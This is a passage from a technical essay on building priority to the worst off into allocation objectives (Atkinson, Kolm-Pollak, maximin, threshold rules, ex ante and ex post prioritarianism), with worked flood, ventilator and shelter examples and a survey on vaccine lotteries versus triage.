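Here e is the constant 2.718…, and κ (kappa) sets the strength of priority. K is the "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be as good for everyone to have as the actual, uneven distribution. With κ = 0.02 the plans score 43.6, 49.5 and 47.4, so B ranks first. With κ = 0.05 they score 33.3, 45.7 and 47.3, so C ranks first. As κ approaches zero, K approaches the average, and as κ grows, K approaches the lowest level. The exchange rate is e^(κ × gap), so it depends on the difference between two people's levels, not their ratio. Adding ten points to every level adds ten to every score and doesn't change the ranking. The right value of κ does depend on the unit, so a designer who switches from hours to minutes must divide κ by 60.

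Most of the other formulas also work without a true zero. The plain sum and fixed group weights need only a unit that means the same for everyone. Maximin and leximax need only the order of people's levels. A guaranteed minimum does require designers to fix one point on the scale, the level below which nobody should fall.

Relief planners often measure a burden, such as the distance to a shelter, instead of a benefit. Applied directly to distances, the Atkinson formula gives an extra kilometre less weight the further someone already has to travel, which is the reverse of priority to the worst off. At α = 1, lengthening a walk from 20 km to 40 km counts the same as lengthening one from 1 km to 2 km. In *A Scalable Optimization Approach for Equitable Facility Location*, Horton, Logan and colleagues (2024) reject the Atkinson formula for burdens for this reason and use Kolm-Pollak with a negative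 κ. The score is then the average distance plus a penalty for inequality. If four people each travel 100 units, the score is 100. If three travel nothing and one travels 400, the average is still 100, but the score is 142.9 at a moderate strength of priority and 190.9 at twice that strength.

Horton and colleagues also found a way to solve the problem quickly enough for cities. An earlier study that they cite tested ten measures of inequality on small random problems, choosing 10 sites out of 60. For eight of the measures, the solver could not solve at least one problem within two hours. Horton and colleagues noticed that if each residential area uses exactly one facility, the computer can calculate the exponential term for every pairing of area and facility in advance. This leaves a linear problem of choosing pairings, which ordinary software can solve even for New York City, with more than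 200 million yes-or-no variables. The same step would work for the Atkinson family, or for any other formula that adds a separate term for each area. Horton and colleagues scale κ to the distances in the final plan, which nobody knows beforehand, so they estimate κ, solve the problem and, if the strength of priority comes out wrong, solve it again with a better estimate. In their tests, the second run was always nearly exact.

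Designers should also check whether averaging within an area hides inequality. If half of one area's 100 residents travel 1 unit and half travel 100, a planner that averages them first treats everyone as travelling 50.5 units and finds no inequality. Applying the formula to the two halves separately gives 62.4.

### Fixed weights and guaranteed minimums

The simplest way to write priority into an objective is to give each group a fixed weight, W = Σ wᵢuᵢ, where wᵢ is how much a point of benefit to group i counts. If the upper town's weight is 1, plan A scores highest when the lower town's weight is below 1.33, plan B when it is between 1.33 and 2, and plan C when it is above 2. Fixed weights have an advantage over α because anyone can read them and argue about them.

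But the weights stay the same when circumstances change. Suppose a fourth plan leaves the lower town at 60 and the upper town at 30. With a weight of 3 on the lower town, it scores 210 against plan C's 185. The planner would push the upper town below the level at which the lower town started to look badly off, and would keep favouring the lower town. Using the Atkinson formula at α = 2, the planner would reject this plan, because the formula's weights depend on people's levels, not their group.

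*Fairness criteria for allocating scarce resources* (Singh, 2020) combines fixed group weights with weights that fall as a group's coverage rises. The planner minimises Σ wᵢnᵢF(yᵢ), where wᵢ is the fixed weight of group i, nᵢ is its size, yᵢ is the share of it that the supply covers, and F is a loss that shrinks more and more slowly as coverage rises. The work grew out of influenza pandemic planning with the Texas health department, which covered four types of vaccine, five priority groups and 254 counties. That version used F = (1 − y)², the square of the uncovered share. When two groups draw on the same vaccine and neither has full coverage, the best allocation makes weight times uncovered share equal for both. For example, if 40% of one group goes without, 20% of a group with twice the weight does. With a linear loss, the group with the highest weight would get every dose until all its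 members had one.

Under a minimum-service constraint, the planner maximises the total among the plans that keep everyone at or above a floor. A floor of 30 rules out plan A and selects B, and a floor of 40 selects C. With a floor of 50, no plan qualifies, so the software returns no answer when people need one. Horton and colleagues describe two long-established versions for siting facilities. Set covering models find the fewest facilities that put everybody within a given distance, and maximal covering models take a fixed number of facilities and put as many people as possible within it. A maximal covering model always has a solution, but it treats someone just beyond the limit the same as someone 50 km beyond it. When supplies are short, a planner using this model will tend to help whoever is easiest to bring within the limit.

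### Maximin and very small gains

Maximin scores a plan by its lowest level, W = min(u₁, …, uₙ). Maximin and leximax both select plan C, and both are limiting cases of the Atkinson family. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020) proves that an Atkinson-type formula picks the leximax solution once inequality aversion is strong enough.

In Harsanyi's antibiotic case, maximin gives the drug to the patient who would benefit less. The objection to maximin gets stronger as the benefit to the worst off gets smaller. Suppose the agency finds one plan that leaves the towns at 45 and 90, and another that leaves both at 45.1. Maximin selects the second, so the better-off town loses 44.9 points so that the worse-off town can gain 0.1. *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model* (Hooker and Williams, 2011) describes how this would happen in a hospital. If one patient is hard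 to treat and each further improvement takes more resources than the last, that patient can absorb nearly all the resources, even though diverting a small amount would greatly help someone else.

Leximax does not avoid this problem. It considers the upper town's level only if the lowest levels are equal. Here they are 45 and 45.1, so the upper town's level has no effect.

The objection does not apply to the Atkinson family at any ordinary value of α. At α = 2, the plan with levels of 45 and 90 scores much higher, and α would have to exceed 300 before the formula favored giving up 44.9 points to gain 0.1. But α has no obvious meaning to the people who must approve it, a problem that threshold rules are meant to solve.

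### Hooker and Williams's threshold rule

Hooker and Williams use maximin until it demands too much and then switch to the plain sum. Following a suggestion by Williams and Cookson, they score a plan for two people like this:

W = 2·min(u₁, u₂) + Δ, if the gap between them is at most Δ

W = u₁ + u₂, if the gap is larger

Δ (delta) is in the same unit as wellbeing. The first line adds Δ so that both lines give the same score when the gap is exactly Δ, which keeps the score from jumping at that boundary.

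| Δ | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 105 | 95 | A |
| 10 | 110 | 105 | 90 + 10 = 100 | A |
| 20 | 110 | 105 | 90 + 20 = 110 | A and C tie |
| 40 | 110 | 70 + 40 = 110 | 90 + 40 = 130 | C |
| 80 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 70 + 80 = 150 | 90 + 80 = 170 | C |

The rule selects plan A until Δ passes 20, and plan C from then on. It never selects plan B, although B is the best plan over a wide range of α. If B's gap is larger than Δ, the rule counts only B's total, which is smaller than A's. If the gap is within Δ, it counts only B's lowest level, which is lower than C's. The rule never selects a compromise that is second best on both measures, which many people would consider a defect.

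For n people the formula becomes

W = (n − 1)Δ + n·u_min + Σ max(0, uᵢ − u_min − Δ)

where u_min is the lowest level. In effect, the planner counts everyone within Δ of the lowest level as if they were at that level, and counts everyone above the band at their own level. Δ therefore marks out who is disadvantaged enough for special consideration, and *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) suggests that this may make it easier to interpret than α.

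Δ is also roughly the most that the planner will take from a better-off person to give a worse-off person almost nothing, so it limits this waste without preventing it. For example, if one option leaves two people at levels of 45 and 90 and the other leaves both at 45.1, the rule chooses the first option as long as Δ is below 44.8. Above that, it chooses the second, as maximin does.

Another difficulty is that priority for the worse off can disappear when the gap is widest. In the first flood, a single medical team could leave the lower and upper towns at 26 and 60 or at 20 and 70. Both plans leave a gap of more than 30 points, so with Δ = 30 the planner compares totals and sends the team to the upper town. The team would go to the lower town only if Δ were above 38. Hooker and Williams treat a wide gap as a sign that helping the worse-off person further would take too much from the other,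 but a gap may also be wide because one town was already poor.

*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a second type of threshold rule, which uses the plain sum until inequality becomes unacceptable and then switches to maximin. For two people, this rule swaps the conditions in Hooker and Williams's formula, so a larger Δ now means more tolerance of inequality. The planner selects C when Δ is below 25, B when it is between 25 and 65, and A when it is above 65. This version is the better starting point for a designer who wants priority to take effect as gaps widen and compromises to have a chance of being chosen.

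### Chen and Hooker's revision and its tests

Hooker and Williams tried their rule on a health budget of £3 million for 33 groups of patients, who needed pacemakers, hip replacements, heart surgery, transplants or kidney dialysis. As Δ rose past about 5.6 QALYs, most of the money for heart bypasses moved to dialysis, which costs more per QALY but goes to people who would otherwise have very little healthy life left. Average QALYs per patient fell from 7.54 to as little as 7.03. Computing the allocation took a fraction of a second, and when Hooker and Williams copied the groups to make 3,300, the slowest case took 51 seconds.

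Two results were odd. Dialysis went first to the patients with the best prospects, and the average rose again to 7.19 at the highest values of Δ. Chen and Hooker traced both results to the same cause. Within the band, only the lowest level affects the score, so many plans tie, and Hooker and Williams broke ties by choosing the plan with the largest total. Suppose Δ is 30 and one plan leaves three people at 20, 22 and 49, while another leaves them at 20, 35 and 35. Both plans score 120. The tie-break picks the first because its total is 91 rather than 90, although the second would have left the person at 22 with 35.

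Chen and Hooker's remedy is to maximise a series of scores. The first is Hooker and Williams's score, which determines the lowest level. The planner then holds that level constant, maximises a second score that gives extra weight to the next-lowest person, and continues up the list. With n people, the k-th lowest gets a weight of n − k + 1, so priority declines with each step. When the next person is more than Δ above the lowest, the planner chooses all the remaining levels by maximising their plain sum. In the three-person case, the second step compares 2 × 22 with 2 × 35 and picks the plan with levels of 20, 35 and 35. The revision doesn't change the choice for the two towns, since only plan C has a lowest level of 45.

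On the same 33 groups, the revised rule almost always took less than half a second to run for each value of Δ. It provided dialysis at much lower values of Δ, and the sickest kidney patients now got it first. The loss in average QALYs was also much larger. The average fell from 7.544 with Δ = 0 to 5.942 with Δ at 13 or more, a drop of 21%. By Hooker and Williams's figures, these patients would average about 4.8 QALYs with no treatment, so the planner gave up about 58% of the QALYs that the treatments could add.

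Part of that loss looks like waste. At the costs Hooker and Williams list, the final plan spends only about £2.6 million of the £3 million. The rest would pay for pacemakers and hip replacements for the groups that gain most from them, and for half of the kidney transplants, which would restore about half of the lost QALYs without taking anything from anyone. A true leximax solution would have to include such improvements. Ties may be responsible for the error. Dialysis brings one group up to exactly 1.0 QALY, level with untreated transplant patients, and the step-by-step procedure could then fix the transplant patients at 1.0 by mistake. Whatever the cause, designers who use the method should check the final plan for unspent resources.

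In Chen and Hooker's other test, a planner preparing for a disaster had to choose where to open shelters, within a budget, and assign each of 50 neighbourhoods to one of them. One version had 25 possible sites and the other had 50. Each neighbourhood's wellbeing was defined as the negative of its distance to its shelter. Most runs took under 10 seconds and none took more than 18. A few neighbourhoods were so far from every possible site that raising Δ soon stopped improving their position. Under plain maximin, only the most distant of these would have counted, and the other disadvantaged neighbourhoods would have been treated arbitrarily. Under the revised rule, several of the other disadvantaged neighbourhoods got closer shelters as Δ rose, while residents of some well-placed neighbourhoods had to travel further.

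The shelter problem was artificial, since Chen and Hooker built it from standard test data about warehouses and customers. They also simplified the model they had borrowed by leaving out uncertain demand and damaged streets, so their solution times are for a planner that already knows how many people will need shelter and which roads will be open.

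## How risk and the severity of the shortage change the ranking

The formulas for adding up gains and losses assume that each person's wellbeing under each plan is known, but a doctor with one free ventilator knows only how likely each patient is to survive. Suppose two patients need the ventilator. It would raise the weaker patient's chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.3 or the stronger patient's from 0.6 to 0.9, an increase of half in either case.

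| Who gets the ventilator | Weaker patient's chance | Stronger patient's chance | Expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker patient | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Stronger patient | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Expected lives are the sum of the patients' survival chances, or the average number of survivors if the same choice came up many times. Ranking by expected lives puts the stronger patient first. Whether a prioritarian agrees depends on how they define "worse off" when outcomes are uncertain. Ex ante prioritarians give priority to people whose prospects are poor before anyone knows the outcome, while ex post prioritarians give it to people who end up badly off.

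### Poor prospects and bad outcomes

To apply ex ante priority, the planner puts survival chances into its formula in place of wellbeing levels. With the Atkinson family at α = 1, it compares the products of the two patients' chances. Treating the weaker patient gives 0.3 × 0.6 and treating the stronger gives 0.2 × 0.9. Both equal 0.18, because only proportional gains matter at α = 1 and the ventilator raises each patient's chance by the same proportion. At any higher α, the weaker patient gets the ventilator. At α = 2, for example, treating the weaker patient scores −5.0 and treating the stronger scores −6.1. The stronger patient gets it at any α below 1.

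Ex post priority works in the other order. The planner first weights the level at which each patient would end up, and then averages over the chances. If g is the weighted value of a level, a patient with survival chance p contributes

p · g(survives) + (1 − p) · g(dies)

Raising a patient's survival probability p by 0.1 adds 0.1 × [g(survives) − g(dies)] to the objective, and raising it by 0.3 adds 0.3 × [g(survives) − g(dies)]. If the two patients have had similar lives so far and would have similar years ahead, this difference in g is the same for both. The stronger patient, whose probability rises by 0.3, then gets the ventilator however large α is. Someone who dies after a 60% chance of survival ends up just as badly off as someone who dies after a 20% chance, so the objective gives no extra weight to a patient for having poor odds.

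A difference in age makes the brackets unequal. Suppose the weaker patient is 40, the stronger is 70, and either would live ten more years after recovering. If wellbeing is the number of years a person gets to live, the planner compares a 0.1 chance of going from 40 to 50 with a 0.3 chance of going from 70 to 80. Because the younger patient's gain in survival chance is only a third as large, that patient's ten years must count more than three times as much as the older patient's for the younger patient to get priority. They count about 1.67 times as much at α = 1 and 2.8 times as much at α = 2, so the younger patient gets priority once α passes about 2.13.

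If the ages are swapped, so that the 70-year-old has the poor odds, ex post priority adds to the stronger patient's lead, which grows to more than eight to one at α = 2. Ex ante priority over survival chances does not depend on age, and at α = 2 it would still give the ventilator to the 70-year-old.

The equal ten-year gains in this example isolate the effect of priority. Usually the younger patient also has more years to gain, and a utilitarian who counts life-years already counts those extra years. If the weaker patient were the 25-year-old man with 50 years ahead of him and the stronger were the 70-year-old woman with 10, he would gain 5 expected years and she would gain 3.

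The ex ante result also depends on where the scale's zero is set. On a scale of survival chances, zero means certain death, however long the patient has already lived. A planner could instead compare expected lifespans. If both patients are 40 and would live ten more years if they survived, the ventilator would raise the weaker patient's expected lifespan from 42 to 43 and the stronger patient's from 46 to 49. These levels are so close together that α would have to reach about 10 before the weaker patient got the ventilator. A specification of "ex ante priority with α = 2" is therefore incomplete without the measure it applies to, such as survival chance or expected lifespan.

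### What each version gives up

In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) describes a choice on which the two versions disagree. One of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is very badly off, at level 10, and the other is very well off, at level 80. Each is equally likely to be the one who is badly off. One act would raise whoever is badly off by 10 points, and the other would raise whoever is well off by 11.

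| Act | Badly-off person | Well-off person | Expected level of each man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the badly off | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Help the well off | 10 | 91 | 50.5 |

A planner with ex post priority helps the badly-off man, since at α = 1 helping him scores 20 × 80 = 1,600 and helping the well-off man scores 10 × 91 = 910. A planner with ex ante priority instead helps whoever is well off, because the two men have identical prospects and this choice makes each man's prospects slightly better.

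Each choice violates a principle that seems hard to deny. The ex ante Pareto principle says that a plan is better if it improves somebody's prospects and worsens nobody's. Ex post priority violates it, because helping the badly-off man lowers the expected level of both men. The Dominance principle says that a plan is better if it would lead to a better outcome however the uncertainty turns out. Ex ante priority violates it by favouring the plan that leads to 10 and 91, even though a prioritarian would judge 20 and 80 a better outcome whether Tom or Ted proves to be badly off. Adler and Norheim (2022) explain in the *Introduction* to *Prioritarianism in Practice* that no version of prioritarianism can satisfy both principles, while utilitarianism does. They extend prioritarianism to uncertain choices in the ex post way, and suggest that prioritarians can accept giving up ex ante Pareto in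 order to take distribution into account.

Parfit gives a reason for accepting it. Helping the well-off man is better for both men in expectation, but everyone knows in advance that it will turn out worse for one of them, the one who is badly off. Not knowing which man this will be makes no moral difference. Parfit adds that a test based on what is expectably better for each person is biased towards utilitarian conclusions, as is Harsanyi's thought experiment, because both include only self-interested reasons.

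This reply is persuasive when the uncertainty is about who will lose. It is less obviously right when only one person is involved.

### The objection from choices for one person

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, base their case against the priority view on such a choice. A person has an even chance of developing either a very severe impairment, which would leave her unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far she can walk. Before anyone knows which it will be, she must take either a treatment that helps only if the impairment is very severe or one that helps only if it is slight. The expected benefits are equal, and she has no preference. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a stranger choosing for her could reasonably have no preference either. A planner with ex post priority has to pick the treatment for the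 very severe impairment, even if the other offers her a somewhat larger expected benefit.

If instead half of a large group were going to develop each impairment, Otsuka and Voorhoeve would also treat the severe one. They think the cases differ in what one could say to the person who loses. *Prioritarianism: A (Pluralist) Defense* (Agmon and Hitchens 2019) gives figures for a version with a child who has an even chance of being disabled or able-bodied. Her welfare in the city would be 40 if she is disabled and 50 if not, and in the country it would be 20 or 90. Her expected welfare is higher in the country, at 55 against 45, but a planner with α = 1 chooses the city because 40 × 50 is more than 20 × 90. If someone sends her to the country and she turns out to be disabled, they can tell her that they were maximising her own expected welfare. They could not say this to a disabled child whose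 able-bodied sibling had received all the gains.

Ex ante priority avoids the objection because, when only one person is involved, the plan with the highest expected wellbeing always gets the highest score. Defenders of ex post priority have to answer the objection, and they have done so in several ways.

Porter denies the intuition. He finds it natural to protect the patient from the chance of a bedridden life even if she slightly prefers the other treatment, since a benefit matters more if she turns out to need it more. He also doubts the survey evidence that Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite. Respondents rated a condition similarly whether they imagined it as their own or as a stranger's, but rating a condition is different from choosing a treatment for somebody.

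Parfit argues that Otsuka and Voorhoeve's position is unstable. In the case of Tom and Ted, Otsuka agrees that the help should go to whoever is badly off. Without Ted, Tom would still face exactly the same prospects. If the larger expected benefit doesn't answer Tom's complaint when Ted is there, Parfit sees no reason why it should when Ted is absent. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can reply that most other people are at middling levels, so helping Tom if he is badly off reduces inequality even without Ted. They accept this, and say they object to the prioritarian's explanation, not necessarily to the choice.

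Parfit tests the explanations by comparing two worlds without inequality. In one, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony. In the other, a billion people each suffer for one minute, which adds up to slightly more suffering. Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse, and only a prioritarian can explain why by pointing to how badly off each person is.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve's fallback is that even if poor outcomes deserve some extra weight within one life, the weight should be greater when the gain and the loss fall on different people. In Parfit's example, Jack is 40 and could have a treatment that lets him live to 70 or one that gives him equal chances of living to 60 or 90. A planner with α = 3, using lifespan as its measure, would narrowly prefer the gamble. It would also accept a similar gamble in which Jack might lose ten years and Jill might gain twenty. Otsuka and Voorhoeve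 would refuse the second gamble because nothing that happens to Jill makes up for Jack's loss. Parfit points out that, on their view, the twenty years from 70 to 90 would add more value to the outcome than Jack's ten years from 60 to 70 if Jack lived them, but less if Jill did. A prioritarian can fairly ask why it should matter who gets the twenty years.

Agmon and Hitchens accept that something changes between the two cases and attribute the change to autonomy. When only one person's life is at stake, a planner has reason to choose as that person would choose for herself, and a prioritarian can value that alongside priority. Otsuka and Voorhoeve try to rule out this explanation by making the child too young to have informed preferences. Agmon and Hitchens reply that her welfare can then be measured only against a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and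 many prioritarians reject such lists.

The autonomy reply is the most useful one for designers. A conscious patient can say whether she would rather risk a helicopter transfer tonight or wait for a safer one tomorrow, and a planner need not apply its priority weights to that choice. If she is unconscious and has left no instructions, Parfit recommends being cautious and giving more weight to avoiding the worse outcomes. The ventilator case is different because the two patients' interests conflict and neither can choose for the other.

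### A formula that shifts with welfare

So far α has stayed the same however severe the shortage. But hospitals seem to treat the sickest first in ordinary times and switch to saving the most lives in a crisis. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, look for a single social welfare function that would justify both practices.

Suppose 1,000 patients need ventilators and only 500 ventilators are available. Of the patients, 300 are vulnerable and have the weaker patient's chances of survival, 0.2 without a ventilator and 0.3 with one. The other 700 have the stronger patient's chances, 0.6 and 0.9. If the vulnerable come first, all 300 get ventilators and the remaining 200 ventilators go to stronger patients. The average survival chance is then 0.57 and the lowest is 0.3. If the stronger patients come first, the average is 0.63 and the lowest is 0.2.

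Combining the two practices with a simple welfare threshold can fail, because the planner needs a score to know how high welfare is. Under one such rule, the planner scores a plan by its lowest chance when welfare is at least 0.5, and by its average when welfare is lower. The plan that puts the vulnerable first has a welfare of 0.57 when scored by its average, which means the planner should use the lowest chance instead. But that score is 0.3, which means the planner should use the average, so neither score satisfies the rule.

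Echenique and colleagues let the weight change gradually and require the score to agree with itself. Their planner gives the lowest chance a weight ρ (rho) that rises with welfare, and gives the average the rest. Welfare v must then satisfy

v = (1 − ρ(v)) · mean + ρ(v) · minimum

A value of v that gives back itself in this way is called a fixed point. Because ρ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, there is exactly one for each plan, so the contradiction disappears. In the simplest case ρ(v) = v. Collecting the terms in v gives

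v = mean / (1 + mean − minimum)

For the plan that puts the vulnerable first, v = 0.57 / 1.27, or about 0.449. This value satisfies the first equation: the average gets a weight of 0.551 and the lowest chance a weight of 0.449, and 0.551 × 0.57 + 0.449 × 0.3 ≈ 0.449.

| Ventilators | Who comes first | Average chance | Lowest chance | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Vulnerable | 0.57 | 0.3 | 0.449 |
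| 500 | Strongest | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.441 |
| 200 | Vulnerable | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.385 |
| 200 | Strongest | 0.54 | 0.2 | 0.403 |

The planner puts the vulnerable first when there are 500 ventilators, even though this is expected to save 60 fewer lives, but puts the strongest first when there are 200. Echenique and colleagues prove that one of these two plans is always at least as good as any mixture, and that for any supply of ventilators, the strongest should come first if the share of vulnerable patients is above a certain threshold. The threshold falls as ventilators become scarcer.

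The formula rests on an assumption called increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must still be better after everyone's level shrinks in the same proportion, but an equal outcome that is better may become worse. For example, a planner using the formula prefers two people at 0.5 each to one at 0.9 and one at 0.3, because the unequal pair scores only 0.46. If every level is halved, the equal pair scores 0.25 and the unequal pair scores 0.26, so the planner prefers the unequal pair. An Atkinson planner's preference would not switch, because with a fixed α it ranks outcomes the same at every scale.

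### How much of the switch comes from the minimum

With 200 ventilators, there are too few for the 300 vulnerable patients, so some of them still have a chance of 0.2 whatever the planner does. The lowest chance is therefore the same under both plans, and only the average can separate them. This seems, from the table, to explain the result more simply than the idea that priority gives way to efficiency as welfare falls. Echenique and colleagues say that when the shortage is this severe, the strongest patients come first whatever the other figures in the model.

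One check is to change how the weight responds to welfare. The planner could give the lowest chance a constant weight of one half, or a weight of 1 − v, which gives the worst off more priority in a crisis. With the weight of 1 − v, the fixed point becomes minimum / (1 − mean + minimum).

| Weight on the lowest chance | 500: vulnerable first | 500: strongest first | 200: vulnerable first | 200: strongest first |
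|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in a crisis (v) | 0.449 | 0.441 | 0.385 | 0.403 |
| Constant (one half) | 0.435 | 0.415 | 0.350 | 0.370 |
| Rises in a crisis (1 − v) | 0.411 | 0.351 | 0.286 | 0.303 |

All three planners give every ventilator to vulnerable patients when there are 300, but to stronger patients when there are 299. In this example the switch comes entirely from measuring the position of the worst off by a single lowest level, not from any weakening of priority. That measure ignores the 299 vulnerable patients whom the planner could have helped. A planner that broke the tie by looking at the next-lowest chance, and so on upwards (the rule most authors call leximin), would put the vulnerable first even with 200 ventilators, as would one with ex ante priority at α = 2.

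The changing weight does matter for other figures. Echenique and colleagues illustrate their model with survival chances of 0.1 and 0.5, both of which a ventilator doubles. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients are vulnerable. If there are enough ventilators for all of them, putting them first raises the lowest chance by 0.1 and lowers the average by 0.06. This is worthwhile only if the lowest chance has a weight above 0.375. The weight equals welfare, which drops below 0.375 when there are fewer than 200 ventilators. So with 180, the planner puts the strongest first, although it could have treated every vulnerable patient. The changing weight weakens priority for the vulnerable only between 150 and 200 ventilators. Below 150, some vulnerable patients go untreated under either order, so the lowest chance stays at 0.1 and the weight doesn't affect the ranking.

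The same case shows that the ranking depends on whom the planner includes. Suppose the planner also counts 1,000 people in a neighbouring district who need no ventilator and have a 0.95 chance of survival under either plan. Welfare is now 0.470 with the vulnerable first and 0.451 with the strongest first, so the planner reverses its decision about the original patients. Under the Atkinson formula, the extra people would not change the ranking. With Echenique and colleagues' formula, a regional planner and a hospital planner could disagree about the same ward simply because the regional planner counts more people.

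The model also treats a patient's survival chance as her level of wellbeing, so its vulnerable patients are worse off only ex ante. If all the patients had lived similar lives, a planner with ex post priority would put the strongest first with either 200 or 500 ventilators, so there would be no change of principle to explain.

### Priority that grows as welfare falls

Echenique and colleagues also work out the opposite case, decreasing inequality aversion, in which a planner cares more about the worst off as society becomes poorer. They compare two people who each earn $50,000 with a pair who earn $95,000 and $25,000. Giving up $20,000 of total income may be worthwhile to keep anyone from coming near the poverty line. If all the incomes double, it may seem better to have one person at $190,000 and one at $50,000 than two at $100,000. At α = 1, a planner would prefer the equal incomes in both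 cases.

Their other examples come from education. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when Indonesia's economy shrank by over 13%, its government directed scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts. The American Rescue Plan of 2021 barred states from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than elsewhere. They suggest that vaccination could follow the same pattern, prioritizing the most vulnerable while immunity is low and efficient coverage later.

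In an extreme version, the planner follows maximin until the worst-off person reaches a set level, then maximises the total. Their general theorem for this direction has a condition that is awkward for emergencies, because it treats an outcome with one person at zero as no better than one with everyone at zero. If a single patient has no chance of survival, every plan then gets the same score. They think a version restricted to levels above zero could probably do without the condition, but a triage planner can't assume that every patient has some chance of survival.

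Setting a threshold for each person, instead of one for the whole society, avoids the circularity, because a planner can check whether a person is below the threshold before it scores anything. The philosopher Roger Crisp defends a view of this kind. In Adler and Norheim's summary, people below the threshold have absolute priority over people above it, benefits to people below it get prioritarian weights, and benefits to people above it are weighted equally. With a threshold at a survival chance of 0.4, the 300 vulnerable patients would come first however few ventilators there were. But it is hard to justify choosing 0.4 over 0.35, and a patient just above the threshold would lose all claim against those below it.

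### Whether priority should weaken in a crisis

The case for weakening priority to the worst off is that inequality may be acceptable for the sake of survival but not for further comfort. Echenique and colleagues say that a society fighting for its existence has to tolerate the inequality that saves the most people. Their example is the reversed evacuation order after Hurricane Katrina, when staff at Memorial Medical Center in New Orleans, which was surrounded by water and without power, took the critically ill out last.

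This history is weaker evidence than it seems that values changed. The staff reasoned that these patients had the "least to lose", which is a judgement about how much rescue would benefit them. A planner with fixed priority weights could have reached the same order from that judgement. A fixed weight may be large enough to justify making other patients wait but too small to justify letting them die.

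There is also an objection in principle to weakening a vulnerable patient's claim because average welfare has fallen. For Parfit, only her own level of welfare matters, and she is no better off because the hospital has filled up. A planner that weakens her claim for this reason is relying on some consideration other than the priority view, which its designers would need to state.

The case for strengthening priority has a similar gap. The examples about income and schooling are plausible largely because losing a dollar does more harm to a family near the poverty line, which a utilitarian already counts. Elderly people's early access to a vaccine may also reflect how much they stand to gain from it. Showing that priority itself should grow would require a case where everyone's wellbeing is lower, the possible benefits are the same size, and the worse-off person's claim seems stronger than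 before.

A crisis can change the weights even if α or κ stays constant. Suppose two groups are at levels of 40 and 80, and a disaster either halves both levels or takes 20 points from each. The table shows how many points the better-off group can lose for each point the worse-off group gains, when the gains are small.

| Formula | Before (40 and 80) | Levels halved (20 and 40) | 20 points lost (20 and 60) |
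|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, α = 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Kolm-Pollak, κ = 0.02 | 2.23 | 1.49 | 2.23 |

The Atkinson formula gives the worst off stronger priority when everyone loses the same amount, and the same priority when everyone loses the same share. Kolm-Pollak keeps priority the same in the first case and weakens it in the second. Designers who want priority to weaken as everyone's levels shrink in proportion can therefore use Kolm-Pollak, which needs no fixed point and still counts each vulnerable patient the planner can treat. Those who want a further change in a crisis can tie it to an outside fact, such as the number of free ventilators. Echenique and colleagues object that each such state then needs its own justification, but the people who must approve the rule can at least see when the weights change and by how much.

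## Setting the strength of priority and deciding who may set it

Any formula that gives priority to the worst off needs a number for its strength, and hardly anyone can say directly whether α should be 1 or 2. It is easier to judge a trade. Suppose one group is at a wellbeing level of 40 and another is at 80, and an official decides that one extra point for the worse-off group is worth two for the other. Under the Atkinson formula, this exchange rate, r, equals the ratio of the two levels raised to the power α. Taking logarithms gives

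α = ln r / ln (higher level / lower level)

The ratio is 2 and r is 2, so α is 1.

### Why one answer is not enough

Suppose the official gives the same answer, two points for one, about groups at 20 and 90. The ratio is then 4.5, and α drops to about 0.46. The table shows what each value of α implies at other gaps.

| Levels | Ratio | α if r is 2 | r at α = 1 | r at α = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
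| 40 and 50 | 1.25 | 3.11 | 1.25 | 1.11 |
| 40 and 80 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 20 and 90 | 4.5 | 0.46 | 4.5 | 2 |

The official's answers are consistent. Counting the worse-off group double however wide the gap means using a fixed group weight, which no single α can reproduce. Kolm-Pollak can't reproduce it either, because its κ is ln r divided by the gap. With r = 2, κ is 0.017 for groups at 40 and 80 but 0.010 for groups at 20 and 90. Designers therefore need answers at several gaps, including the widest the planner is likely to meet, and should pick the formula whose exchange rates come closest to those answers. Questions about narrow gaps are a poor guide because a small change in the answer changes α a lot. With levels of 40 and 50, changing the answer from 1.2 to 1.5 raises α from about 0.8 to 1.8.

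The calculation also assumes small gains. In the flood with three plans, an official who finds the move from plan A (20 and 90) to plan B (35 and 70) only just worthwhile has accepted a loss of 20 for a gain of 15, a rate of 1.33. From that rate and the starting ratio of 4.5, the formula gives an α of 0.19, but the correct figure is about 0.27 because the gap narrows during the move. For large changes, designers should find the α at which the two plans score the same.

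### Surveys and what they can justify

A committee does not always have to agree on α, because one plan can be best over a wide range of values. Plan B, for example, is best from about 0.27 to 1.73. Suppose half the committee would give up 1.5 points for someone at level 80 to gain one point for someone at level 40, and the other half would give up 3. Their values of α are 0.58 and 1.58, so both halves choose plan B. A member who would give up 4 points has an α of 2 and chooses plan C. By running the planner over the whole range of answers, a committee can find out which of its disagreements would change who gets help.

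For the disagreements that do matter, one option is to ask the public. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment conducted between November 2020 and May 2021 with 15,380 people in 14 countries. Respondents read about a clinic with 1,000 nurses and 500 doses of Covid-19 vaccine. A randomly chosen half read that the clinic would draw 500 names from a container. The others read that independent physicians would study the nurses' medical histories and pick the 500 who would benefit most. Respondents then rated their agreement that the method they read about was appropriate, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree).

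Average support was 37.25 for the lottery and 61.19 for the committee. The committee scored higher in every country, though support for the lottery ranged from 21.1 in Chile to 62.33 in India. Men, people with higher incomes, people with less education and those on the political right supported the lottery more than others did.

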